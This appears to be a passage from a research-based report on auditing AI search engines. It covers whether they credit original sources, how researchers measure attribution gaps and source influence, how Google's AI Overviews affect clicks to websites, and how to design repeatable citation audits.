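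Bridgman and Owen conclude that naming the source is a design choice, because naming rates rose to between 74% and 97% under the best conditions they tried. But in those conditions, the question named the outlet and asked for citations. Repeating a name the user has supplied is much easier than working out which newsroom did the reporting. The higher rates prove that a model can name a publisher in its text when asked, but not that it can identify the publisher that deserves the credit.

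### Copies and machine-written pages

One article often appears on several sites, and an engine may cite any of them. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of Texas Tribune articles for three of the ten excerpts, despite Perplexity's partnership with the Tribune. The free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy for one. A syndicated version is a licensed republication, so citing it isn't false, but readers who click the link visit the republisher's site instead of the original publisher's.

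Blocking an engine can make this worse for the publisher. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still cited the Yahoo News version of a USA Today article. Paywalls don't seem to keep reporting out of answers either. Bridgman and Owen found that models covered the distinctive reporting of paywalled articles in 64% of responses, compared with 70% for free articles. They think the models usually found the same story free elsewhere, though the logs showed some direct citations to paywalled pages.

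A tester can sometimes identify the original from dates and credit lines, but a site that rewrites a press release may give no sign of its source, so sorting originals from copies is slow. Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to automate, such as whether a machine wrote the cited page.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the same web pages that users see. The four engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers managed to extract text from 19,154 of them. They ran the text through Pangram, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote it. Pangram rated 3,056 pages, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be machine-written. Copilot had the largest share by a wide margin, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity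 at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. (The denominators behind these shares don't all match the paper's other counts, so the order of the lower three is less certain than Copilot's lead.)

The overall figure is more likely too low than too high. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts they had generated, it made no mistakes. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written news. If it missed the same proportion of machine-written pages in the main sample, the true share would be about 23%. That correction assumes that all 105 articles were machine-written, which the researchers could not confirm, and that news articles are as hard to classify as the health and climate pages in the sample. GPTZero, another detector, missed about as many of the 105 but disagreed with Pangram on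 19 of them, so a different tool would flag a somewhat different set of pages.

A machine-written page can also be the right one to credit. Many of the flagged pages on government sites came from PubMed Central, the US archive of biomedical research papers. The original source of a paper's results is the scientist who did the research, even if a chatbot drafted the paper and a person later rewrote it for a blog. Testers have reason to look more closely at machine-written pages, because it is so easy to generate text from other people's pages, but they can't decide who should get the credit from machine authorship alone.

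The flagged pages were spread across many sites. The 25 sites that the engines cited most often accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages, and two-thirds of the sites with any flagged page had exactly one. Blocking a list of bad sites therefore wouldn't remove most of the flagged pages, so an engine developer would have to judge pages one at a time.

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of cited pages more broadly. They collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions, and a judge model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three measures cover the content's relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five cover the page's freshness, its openness about its owner, its openness about its author, the site's authority, and how easy the page is to read. GPT-5 came first overall and on six of the eight measures.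 Grok 4.1 Fast came second, and a search tool from GenseeAI, a company one of the authors is affiliated with, came third.

Jin and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of two graduate students on 45 pages. They say its average error was within half a point on every measure, but their results show an error of 0.91 for freshness and slightly over half a point for relevance and ownership. On a five-point scale, the freshness error is large enough that it could change the ranking of systems with similar freshness scores.

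None of SourceBench's eight measures covers who published the information first, and some could favor a copy, so an engine could improve its score while crediting fewer of the people who did the work. For example, a national newspaper that rewrites a local paper's scoop will usually score higher on authority. If the local paper pays for its reporters with intrusive advertising, it also loses points for layout. The top grade for factual accuracy goes to a page with verifiable claims and citations, preferably to primary sources, so a well-referenced summary of the lawn trial might outscore the university's own announcement.

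Jin and colleagues also found that a model without step-by-step reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did with a worse one. This is to be expected when a model can cite only what its search returns.

People can also easily credit a secondary source instead of the original, as happened with one figure from the research on attribution. Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan wrote in Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) that more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models gave no attribution. They credited the figure to the AI Disclosures Project, the Social Science Research Council program that measured it. Kochetkov (2026) then gave the same figure in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, but credited Hardinges and Bejan.

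Kochetkov's citation would pass any test of whether the cited page supports the claim, because the Creative Commons page does contain the figure. But a reader who stops at that page misses some of the context. The answers date from March and April 2025, before most of the models now in use existed. The original count was 4,170 answers without citations out of 13,929, or 29.9%, so "more than 30%" is a slight exaggeration introduced in the retelling. More than half of those 4,170 answers came from Gemini models, which made up only 17% of the sample, and without Gemini the share of answers lacking citations falls to 17%.

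### Comparing what an engine read with what it credited

That count comes from the Social Science Research Council study, in which Ilan Strauss and colleagues tried to measure uncredited use directly. They used records from LMArena, a site where users put a question to two models and compare the answers. Each record included a search log, which lists the pages that the system reported visiting. The researchers stripped tracking codes from the addresses, removed duplicates, and discarded citations that pointed to nothing or to pages outside the log. They defined an answer's attribution gap as the number of pages in the log that the answer didn't cite.

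| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

These raw gaps partly reflect which questions each model received and how many pages it read. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a two-part statistical model that estimates the chance that an answer has any gap and the size of the gap when there is one. Multiplying the two gives the expected gap. For a typical question about current affairs, with five search results, Gemini had a 70.3% chance of a gap and an expected gap of 3.04 pages. Sonar had a 99.3% chance of a gap but almost the same expected gap, 3.12 pages. GPT-4o had an expected gap of 0.18 pages.

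They also estimated how many more citations a model gives when it reads more pages. Because two models had answered each question, they could compare the pair and cancel out whatever made the question easy or hard to source:

difference in citations = β × difference in pages read + adjustments for answer length, topic and the rival model

Here β is the number of additional citations a model gives for each additional page it reads, and it ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 across 11 models. A model that read ten more pages than its rival gave about two more citations at the bottom of that range and four or five at the top. β varied more among models from the same company than between companies, with one version of Sonar at 0.19 and another at 0.44. The researchers infer that poor crediting results from design choices rather than technical limits.

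The spread within one company suggests that developers have room to change how much their engines cite. But β doesn't measure the share of deserving pages that got credit. Suppose an engine reads five pages about lawns and cites them all, then reads five more that repeat the first five and cites none. Its β for the additional pages is zero, but it has arguably done nothing wrong unless one of the later pages was the original source. An engine that cited all ten would have a perfect β, but its answer would be cluttered.

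Incomplete logs are a more serious problem. The researchers think GPT-4o's gap is tiny because OpenAI trimmed the log to the pages that the answer cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log, so either the log was incomplete or the model was citing from memory. In limited checks, the researchers also saw many more visits in OpenAI's consumer product than in the logs it gave developers. A company can reduce its measured gap to zero by deleting uncited pages from the log, without crediting any more publishers, while a company that provides a fuller log looks worse.

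Gemini's 92% needs caution for a different reason. The researchers counted references in the text of the answer, but Google gives developers its citations as separate data, so the count may have missed some of the credit Gemini gave. When Allaham and Diakopoulos collected answers from Gemini's public website, they found an average of 7.3 cited sources per response. The later date and different questions may explain some of the difference, but it is too large to treat the 92% as a description of what Gemini's users see.

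The log test also misses any use of a source that leaves no log entry, such as when a model draws on its training data. About 16% of the answers in the study involved no recorded page visits, although every model had search available. In a separate part of their audit, Bridgman and Owen switched search off and asked about Canadian news stories from before each model's training cutoff. In 74% of responses, the models showed at least some knowledge of the story, and 92% of those responses mentioned no source.

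### Reading a page and using it

Even a complete log would record only which pages an engine retrieved, not which ones it relied on. A careful writer may read ten pages, rely on three and cite only those three. Engines, too, often have good reason not to cite a page they retrieved, as Tian and colleagues' comparison suggested.

The Social Science Research Council study deals with this objection by assuming that every page in a log is relevant because the provider has already filtered out the rest. If that is wrong, the gap overstates the credit that engines owe, but it understates that credit if providers have also removed pages the model used. An outsider can't tell which error is larger. The researchers propose a standard record that lists every retrieved page with the relevance score the engine gave it. A tester could then focus on pages that the engine ranked highly but didn't credit.

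An engine can also credit pages it made little use of and leave out the source of something it did write. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about 161,000 citations from the websites and apps of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They found that nearly 40% of the citations never entered the body of the answer. They also could not match about 13% of the brand appearances in the answers to any source cited at the time.

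To close the gap between reading and using, researchers have tried to measure how much each page influenced the text. The cheapest method compares the page with the answer, as in the influence score of Zhang and colleagues:

influence = 0.20 × min(references ÷ 3, 1) + 0.15 × (1 − position of first reference) + 0.20 × share of paragraphs covered + 0.25 × word similarity + 0.20 × phrase overlap

Position runs from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end. Word similarity weights unusual words more heavily than common ones, and phrase overlap averages the matches for two-word and three-word sequences. Suppose the answer about the lawn refers to a page twice, first a tenth of the way through, and draws on it in half the paragraphs. If word similarity is 0.40 and phrase overlap is 0.10, the page scores about 0.49.

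If the engine deletes both references and changes nothing else, the score falls by more than half, although the page shaped the answer just as much. The formula works tolerably well for comparing pages that an engine cites, which is what Zhang and colleagues built it for, but it detects uncredited use poorly because it counts being cited as part of being influential. Paraphrasing also lowers the score. News pages averaged 0.07 and encyclopedia pages 0.21, even though engines selected news often. The news articles may have mattered less, or the engines may have reworded them more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a proxy, not a measure of cause.

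Testing whether a source caused an answer requires changing what the engine reads. The basic method is to remove one page, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Testing every passage separately could take hundreds of reruns for a single answer, so Hardinges and Bejan also survey ways to reduce the computation. AttriBoT removes large blocks of text first, then examines smaller pieces within the blocks that affected the answer. ContextCite removes random sets of sources and uses the results to predict the effect of each one. Other methods avoid reruns by measuring the model's internal attention to each source or how sensitive the output is to small changes in the source.

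Removing one page at a time fails when two pages contain the same information. If the university's press release and the gardening site both state that taller grass halves the weeds, the engine can still write that sentence when either page is removed. Each page then appears to have had no influence, although removing both would make the sentence disappear.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, handle this case better. The tester imagines adding the pages in every possible order and averages what each page contributes when it is added. Whichever of the two lawn pages comes first contributes the whole claim and the other contributes nothing, so each averages one half. An exact calculation needs an answer for every combination of pages, which means 1,024 answers for ten pages. It needs more if the engine's answers vary between attempts. In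 practice, testers have to estimate from a sample of combinations. Hardinges and Bejan report that OpenMined, a group that develops privacy-preserving data tools, is experimenting with the method, and that the company Parallel already uses it to tell writers what their content is worth to AI agents.

Someone would still have to decide how much a source must influence an answer to be credited. The UK's competition authority dropped a "significant contribution" test from its attribution rules, and the methods above give no natural threshold that would make such a test easy to apply. Outsiders can also rarely run these methods on a commercial engine.

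Researchers have applied the same reasoning to training data, asking how the output would change if the model had never seen a particular document. Retraining a large model for each document is impractical, so they estimate the effect mathematically. The direct calculation needs a table with an entry for every pair of parameters, which is far too large to store for a model with a trillion parameters. Hardinges and Bejan report that approximations become unreliable as models grow, and that different approximations often identify different documents as influential. Those documents may also have no record of who wrote them.

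Better influence measures would help show which retrieved pages an answer depends on, but they would not identify the original source. In the lawn example, the university that ran the trial and the site that copied its press release each receive half the credit, because the engine could have learned the fact from either. To give the university more credit, the tester still has to establish who published first.

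## Measuring whether users reach the source

An engine can credit the right university for the lawn trial without sending any visitors to its website. The citation tests described so far would not detect this, because they examine only the answer, and visits depend on what people do after reading it. The engine's operator sees every click on its links, while a website's owner sees only the visits that reach the site. Outside researchers see neither unless they recruit users who agree to share their browsing.

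### Seven measures and who holds the data

| Measure | How to calculate it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Links shown | Count the source links in an answer | Anyone who can run the search |
| Impressions | Count the times a site's link appeared to users | Engine; each site for its own links, if the engine reports them |
| Click-through rate | Clicks ÷ impressions | Engine; each site for its own links, if the engine reports them |
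| Outbound clicks per search | Clicks to outside websites ÷ searches | Engine; researchers who record users' browsing |
| Zero-click share | Searches with no click to an outside website ÷ all searches | Engine; researchers who record users' browsing |
| Referrals | Count the visits that came from an engine's links | Each site, through its own analytics |
| Pages crawled per visitor sent | Pages the engine's crawler fetched ÷ referrals | Each site, through its server logs; network companies that carry traffic for many sites |

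A site can lose visits even when its citation in an AI answer has a high click-through rate. Suppose 1,000 people search for how to treat a weedy lawn, and a gardening site's link gets 20 clicks. Google then adds an AI Overview that cites the site. In the next 1,000 searches, the citation gets 10 clicks and the ordinary link gets 6. The citation has the higher click-through rate, 1% against 0.6%, but the site's total visits have fallen from 20 to 16.

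Until recently, site owners couldn't make even this comparison. In June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports that counted impressions in AI features, at first for only some sites. Google added clicks and click-through rates on December 1. The deadline for supplying them to UK publishers was December 3, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

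One measure is the ratio of pages an engine crawls on a site to visitors it sends there. If a crawler fetches 5,000 pages from the gardening site in a month and the engine sends 50 visitors, the ratio is 100 to 1. But the ratio also rises when the crawler checks the same pages more often, and when apps hide where visitors came from. One crawler may also collect pages for several purposes, such as ordinary search and AI answers. A site can use the ratio to follow one engine over time, but comparing engines is harder, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the engine credited the site in its answers.

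The share of searches that end without a click (the zero-click share) can't be treated as a measure of harm to users, because a search can succeed without a click. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed recordings of search sessions. They rated 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click as successful and 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click as unsuccessful. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these percentages are not estimates for all searches.

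### The Agarwal and Sen experiment

The best evidence on how AI Overviews affect visits comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026, they recruited US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks, and 1,065 passed a check for enough recent desktop activity.

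The researchers randomly divided them into three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google's results as usual.
- 374 people had AI Overviews hidden. The extension removed each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

The extension recorded when Google would have shown an overview, even when the extension hid it. This let the researchers compare the same kind of search with and without an overview. More than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so few can have changed their behavior to suit the study.

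In the June revision, as PPC Land reports, people who saw an overview made 0.37 outbound clicks per search, compared with 0.62 when the extension hid it. The zero-click share was 73% with the overview and 54% without. The April draft gave 0.38 and 0.61 clicks, and zero-click shares of 72% and 54%. These counts leave out clicks on ads.

For 1,000 searches on which Google would show an overview, the revised figures work out as follows:

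| | Overview hidden | Overview shown |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound clicks | 620 | 370 |
| Of which from citations in the overview | 0 | about 26 |
| Searches with no outbound click | 540 | 730 |

The citation row uses the 7% share of outbound clicks from *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026). Agarwal and Sen, writing in ProMarket, put the share at about 8%, which would raise the row to 30 clicks. Either way, the net loss of 250 clicks already accounts for visits from citations. At 7%, clicks on the ordinary results fell by about 276, and citations made up for only 26 of them. To close the gap, citations would have needed to attract more than ten times as many clicks without taking any from the results below.

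Almost all of the loss came from searches in which people no longer visited any website. Searches with at least one click averaged about 1.35 clicks without the overview and 1.37 with it.

Two checks support the conclusion that the overviews caused the loss. When Google produced no overview for the extension to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often, 0.63 and 0.66 times per search in the April draft. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that clicks fell among the people who now saw overviews and rose among those who no longer did. Only about 60% of participants kept the extension for this stage, so the swap is weaker evidence than the original comparison.

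The loss is smaller across all searches, because Google showed overviews on only about 41% of them. In the April draft, people made 0.52 outbound clicks per search with Google as usual, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 they made with overviews hidden. Many searches end without a click for reasons other than AI. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. In the experiment, about half of the searches with no overview also ended without one, so AI can't explain the whole 68%.

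The effect varied with the overview's position and the type of search. Overviews at the top of the page reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while those lower down had no measurable effect. But Google chose the positions, and it may put overviews lower on searches where people would click anyway. The revised paper also found a clear loss of clicks on informational searches, such as the one about the lawn, but none on searches for a particular website or for something to buy. There were fewer searches of those kinds, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

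If overviews made searching easier, people might search more and make up for some of the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of searches, which averaged 98 per person over two weeks. But the estimate was imprecise, with a margin of error from 22% fewer searches to 12% more when overviews were hidden. Total clicks per person are more informative because they reflect any change in how often people searched. On searches that triggered an overview, people made about 16 outbound clicks over the two weeks when it was shown and about 24 when it was hidden.

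People sent to AI Mode clicked through to other sites even less, averaging 0.36 outbound clicks per search compared with 0.53 for people who used Google as usual. That comparison is less reliable because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. The researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, which would tend to raise clicks per search in AI Mode, so the true gap may be wider.

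The experiment covers desktop users in the United States and the design Google used in early 2026. Radsch expects larger losses on phones. This is plausible because an overview takes up more of a small screen, but the experiment didn't test phones. The experiment also can't show how many visits ChatGPT or Perplexity divert, since people may use those engines for different questions.

### Whether users were better off

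At the end of the study, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. Average ratings were about 4 out of 5 whether or not people had seen overviews. The AI Mode group rated satisfaction 1.14 points lower, quality 1.15 lower and ease 0.87 lower, so the survey could detect a large change in experience even two weeks after the change began.

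Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert visits without measurably improving the user's experience. Radsch's headline goes further, saying they give users nothing, which the experiment doesn't establish. People who saw overviews opened fewer pages and were just as satisfied, so some of them may have saved time. Agarwal accepted in an interview with Seufert (*Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*) that the survey could have missed small gains in convenience that people had forgotten after two weeks. The survey also didn't test whether people got correct information, and a user who trusts a wrong overview may still be satisfied.

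### Comparing searches, dates and single sites

Most other evidence comes from designs that can't separate the effect of an AI answer from other causes. The best-known example is a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, report that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

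Overviews appear more often for long queries and questions, and people who ask questions may click less anyway. Chapekis and colleagues found that the differences remained after they adjusted for such features and for individual habits, but they make no causal claim. They also reran the searches on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks later, rather than recording the pages people saw, so some results would have changed. Google dismissed the study for what it called "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

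In the experiment's sample, Pew's method of comparing different searches, some with an overview and some without, would have given nearly the right answer for clicks. Pew had no way of knowing this in 2025. Among people who used Google as usual, searches with an overview led to an average of 0.38 clicks and searches without one led to 0.63, a gap of 0.25. In the random comparison, the overview reduced clicks by 0.24. Pew's method would have been slightly less accurate for the zero-click share, with a gap of 22 percentage points against a measured effect of 18.

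The two studies differ much more in their click levels than in their proportional drops. Pew looked only at the next page a person opened after each visit to a results page, and matched it to links collected later. Agarwal and Sen counted every outbound click from a search. Comparing Pew's 8% with the experiment's 0.37 clicks per search would therefore wrongly suggest that clicking rose.

Another approach is to compare traffic before and after an engine adds AI answers. Google launched AI Overviews in France on July 22, 2026, and the search consultant Glenn Gabe published charts for five websites. *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400* (Rijo, 2026) reports that another of the sites fell from about 80 clicks a day to 25, and that two of the five held steady. A gradual decline in interest would not easily explain a sudden drop on the launch date. But Google also launched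 a new search box, AI Mode and another AI feature that day, late July is holiday season in France, and Gabe chose the sites himself. The charts show that some sites lost visits abruptly when Google changed its search page, but not how much of the loss came from AI Overviews or how typical those sites were.

A comparison group would help with the seasonal problem. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compare English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in other languages, so that changes in interest common to all the languages cancel out. Agarwal and Sen note that an event affecting only English readers would still distort the result.

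In August 2026, Google began letting sites worldwide leave its AI features while staying in ordinary search. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) tested the value of AI citations by taking his own site out for 28 days and comparing its total clicks with those from a period when it was included. He estimated that links in AI features had a click-through rate of 0.9%, more than double the site's overall rate, and supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. He also estimated that the site's ordinary links got about 2% more clicks when it appeared in AI answers.

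Those percentages are based on few clicks. The site had 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, so a rate of 0.9% means between five and nine clicks a day. Normal variation in traffic could change that number considerably. Shepard warns against applying the result to other sites, and he had worked to win AI citations for this one.

Shepard's 21% and the experiment's 7% are shares of different totals, so they don't contradict each other. Shepard estimated the share of one site's Google clicks that came from AI features. For searches with an overview, Agarwal and Sen measured the share of clicks to all websites that came from citations. When Shepard's site left the AI features, it lost its citations, but Google could still show an overview built from other sites' pages above its ordinary link. His test therefore estimates how many clicks a site loses if it is the only one to leave. That loss may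 be a good reason to stay in, but the test doesn't estimate how many clicks the site had already lost because of overviews.

### Fewer but better clicks

Google has argued that its AI features send websites better visitors. Radsch reports that Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, said in 2025 that click volume was stable and click quality had risen. Reid has also said that overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which a user opens a page and leaves almost at once. Google has not released data that would let outsiders check this claim. It also tells site owners that its AI features can reach people who are more inclined to spend time on a site, subscribe or buy something.

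On searches that would trigger an overview, Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in three signs of visit quality between the groups with and without overviews. In both groups, about 40% of clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and time on the site was similar. If overviews mostly prevented worthless visits, the extra visits in the group without overviews should have lowered that group's average quality.

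This is strong evidence against the claim that most of the lost clicks were bounces. If 18% of the 370 visits made with an overview in the 1,000 searches were bounces, and all 250 additional visits without the overview were too, the bounce rate without the overview would be 51%. If only 25% of the additional visits were bounces, that rate would be about 21%, which would be much harder to distinguish from 18%.

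The experiment doesn't test whether the few people who click a citation are unusually valuable. Citations accounted for only 7% or 8% of clicks, too few to analyze separately, and the researchers couldn't see purchases. Sen told Seufert that Google might have found a difference in its much larger data or in purchases. Even so, if a site lost 40% of its visits, each remaining visit would have to be worth about two-thirds more to make up the loss.

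*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) reports Google's newer claim that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Most of the sites that Wilson-Beales checked did not have a higher rate, and *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) found that the combined AI click-through rate across ten sites was less than half the rate for web search. Neither set of sites represents the web as a whole. Even a representative sample would leave the main question open, because Search Console can't count the visits people would have made without the AI answer.

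### Why better citations may not bring more visits

A user who has learned from the answer how high to set the mower may have no reason to open the source, however good the citation is. Correcting the citation to credit the university instead of a gardening site would direct any visit to the university, but it wouldn't give the user a new reason to visit.

More links may also divide the same few clicks among more sites. Wilson-Beales compared sites across two periods and found that impressions in Google's AI search features rose on all of them, while click-through rates fell on most. This could have other causes, such as a change in the questions people asked, but it shows that a site can appear more often without a matching rise in visits.

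Making sources easier to see doesn't reliably change what people do with them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that compared four ways of presenting citations with a version that had none. The designs had a limited effect on behavior, but people who saw sources in a permanent sidebar agreed more with the claims in the answer. If that result holds elsewhere, a prominent list of sources can make an answer more convincing to people who never open the sources.

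Page design may matter more than the citations. Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent. Agarwal also told Seufert that an engine could show only a line or two of the overview, move it down the page or let users choose to open it. The experiment ended in February, before Google announced extra links and page previews in May, so it can't show whether those changes brought more visits. An engine company could find out by randomly assigning users to the old or new design and counting their visits to all outside websites, including visits from the ordinary results.

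Such a test would also need to check whether users got what they wanted. In one of Microsoft's ranking experiments, Hwang and colleagues found that clicks rose while the estimated number of successful searches without a click fell. Their measure of user success showed no significant gain overall, although the new ranking was an improvement when judged by clicks alone.

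## Running an audit whose results can be relied on

An outside auditor can combine the tests of support, credit and visibility into one audit of an answer engine. A second auditor who follows the same plan should get much the same figures. This is hard because an engine may cite different pages each time it is asked the same question, and its operator can change it at any time.

### Choosing the questions

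An audit's overall score depends heavily on its mix of questions. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in the overviews. But 51% of the searches were about sports and only 278 were about health, and 74 of those produced an overview. The 11.0% is therefore a poor guide to how well the cited pages support Google's medical advice.

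To avoid this, the auditor can decide in advance how many questions to ask for each topic, language and level of risk. Questions about drug doses should make up a larger share of the audit than they do of searches, and the auditor can then weight them by their share of searches when calculating an overall figure. Fluent speakers should write the questions in each language, since a translated question may not match what people type.

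*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) took 117 product questions from public records of real chats and kept the original spelling. Even trivial edits to a query can change the list of sources in an AI answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) made such edits to 200 queries, for example changing "what is" to "what's". On a scale where 1 means identical ranked lists, the lists of sources in AI Overviews scored 0.69 when the same query ran twice and 0.49 after an edit. An audit should therefore include several wordings of each question. It should also include some follow-up questions, because people in a conversation often spread a request over several turns (*Scoring With the Engine*, 2026).

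### Testing the product people use

The programming interface (API) that developers use to reach a model is easier to test than a website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put each question to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and then, a fraction of a second later, to the matching API. On average, the website and the API both cited 12.0% of the sites that either one cited for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini.

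Some of that difference is ordinary variation between runs, so the auditor also needs to know how much two answers from the same website differ. Grossman and colleagues checked this for a commercial service that collects Google's results automatically. The service's AI Overviews matched those in a signed-in browser as closely as they matched a second collection by the service, with a score of 0.67 in both cases. This is good evidence that the service was a fair substitute for the browser.

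Using the API instead of the website can affect the quality of answers as well as their sources. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave seven chatbot systems the same test questions by both routes, and accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. Changing the API's settings to imitate the website did not reliably close the gap. They turned web search off where they could, so they didn't measure citations.

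The audit's main figures should therefore come from the website. The API is still useful for experiments because the auditor can choose the model. OpenAI's API also ties each citation to a stretch of text, whereas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that citations on the ChatGPT website applied to the whole response.

For each run, the auditor should save a screenshot, the underlying data and the text of every cited page before any of them can change. The auditor should also record the date, location, language, device, search setting and any model name shown. In the data for *Scoring With the Engine*, the snapshots for June 4 and 5 were exact duplicates, so the second day added rows but possibly no new evidence.

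### How much citations vary between identical runs

Sielinski (2026), who works for an AI visibility company, measured this variation in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*. The study submitted 200 questions on each of three shopping topics to three engines, once a day for nine days. It calculated the overlap between two answers as the number of websites both cited, divided by the number at least one cited. If two answers each cite five websites and share three, the overlap is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%.

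Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, repeated questions in German from Switzerland up to ten times within about a day. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time.

| Product | Sielinski (median, websites) | Schulte and colleagues (mean, sources) | Grossman and colleagues (mean, pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 50% | 28% | – |
| ChatGPT search | 33–40% | 23% | – |
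| Gemini | 29–31% | 51% | 46% |
| Google AI Mode | – | 32% | – |
| Google AI Overviews | – | – | 66% |
| Ordinary Google results | – | – | 78% |

Changes to pages on the most-cited websites can't explain most of the variation in citations between runs. Sielinski extracted the readable text of each page and computed its SHA-256 checksum, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. For these websites, the codes mostly stayed the same from day to day while the citations shifted.

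A changed code is weaker evidence than an unchanged one. Runner's World pages cited by Perplexity produced new codes every day, perhaps because of timestamps or advertisements. The control also missed blocked pages, videos and PDFs, and it could not detect a new rival page or a change in the engine's search index. But Sielinski also ran the questions about running gear every ten minutes for about four hours, and the citations still changed. The web changes little in ten minutes, so the engines probably caused most of that variation.

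Waiting a day seems to add little variation. Schulte and colleagues found average overlaps of 32–43% within a day and 34–42% between consecutive days. Citation patterns change more over longer periods. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked which pages within a website drew the most citations. After two weeks, 40% of that pattern remained for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and 0%. An audit of which sources an engine credits can therefore be out of date within a few months.

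Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) prove mathematically in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that an auditor must ask a question at least twice on each occasion to separate random variation from real change. (They run a company that sells such measurements.) With one run a day, the auditor can't tell whether a source that disappears has lost its place or was left out by chance. Even a source that is absent from three runs in a row could still appear in up to 63% of runs, at the 95% confidence level.

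Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least eight times a day when tracking sources. But an auditor estimating an engine's overall support rate will usually learn more from asking new questions than from running an old one an eighth time.

### What the variation means for rankings

Sielinski found Perplexity the most consistent of the three engines and Gemini the least, while Schulte and colleagues found Gemini the most consistent. The two studies differed in language, topics and method, so each ranking may be right for its own study's questions, but neither supports a general claim about which engine is most consistent.

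Rankings of sources based on a single sample are also unreliable. In one sample of 200 questions to ChatGPT search, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of citations and Runner's World 6.0%. Sielinski treats them as tied because their 95% intervals, 5.5–12.5% and 4.0–8.0%, overlap. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so the auditor should calculate an interval for the difference itself. Here the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, plus or minus 4, if the two shares are independent, so this sample can't quite separate the two sources. Repeating the sampling helped. Over 25 batches, Tom's Guide remained a fairly stable leader, with between 9.4% and 12.5% of citations.

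An audit needs to ask every engine the same questions, so that none looks better because it got easier ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this in *Navigating the Shift* and calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling those questions.

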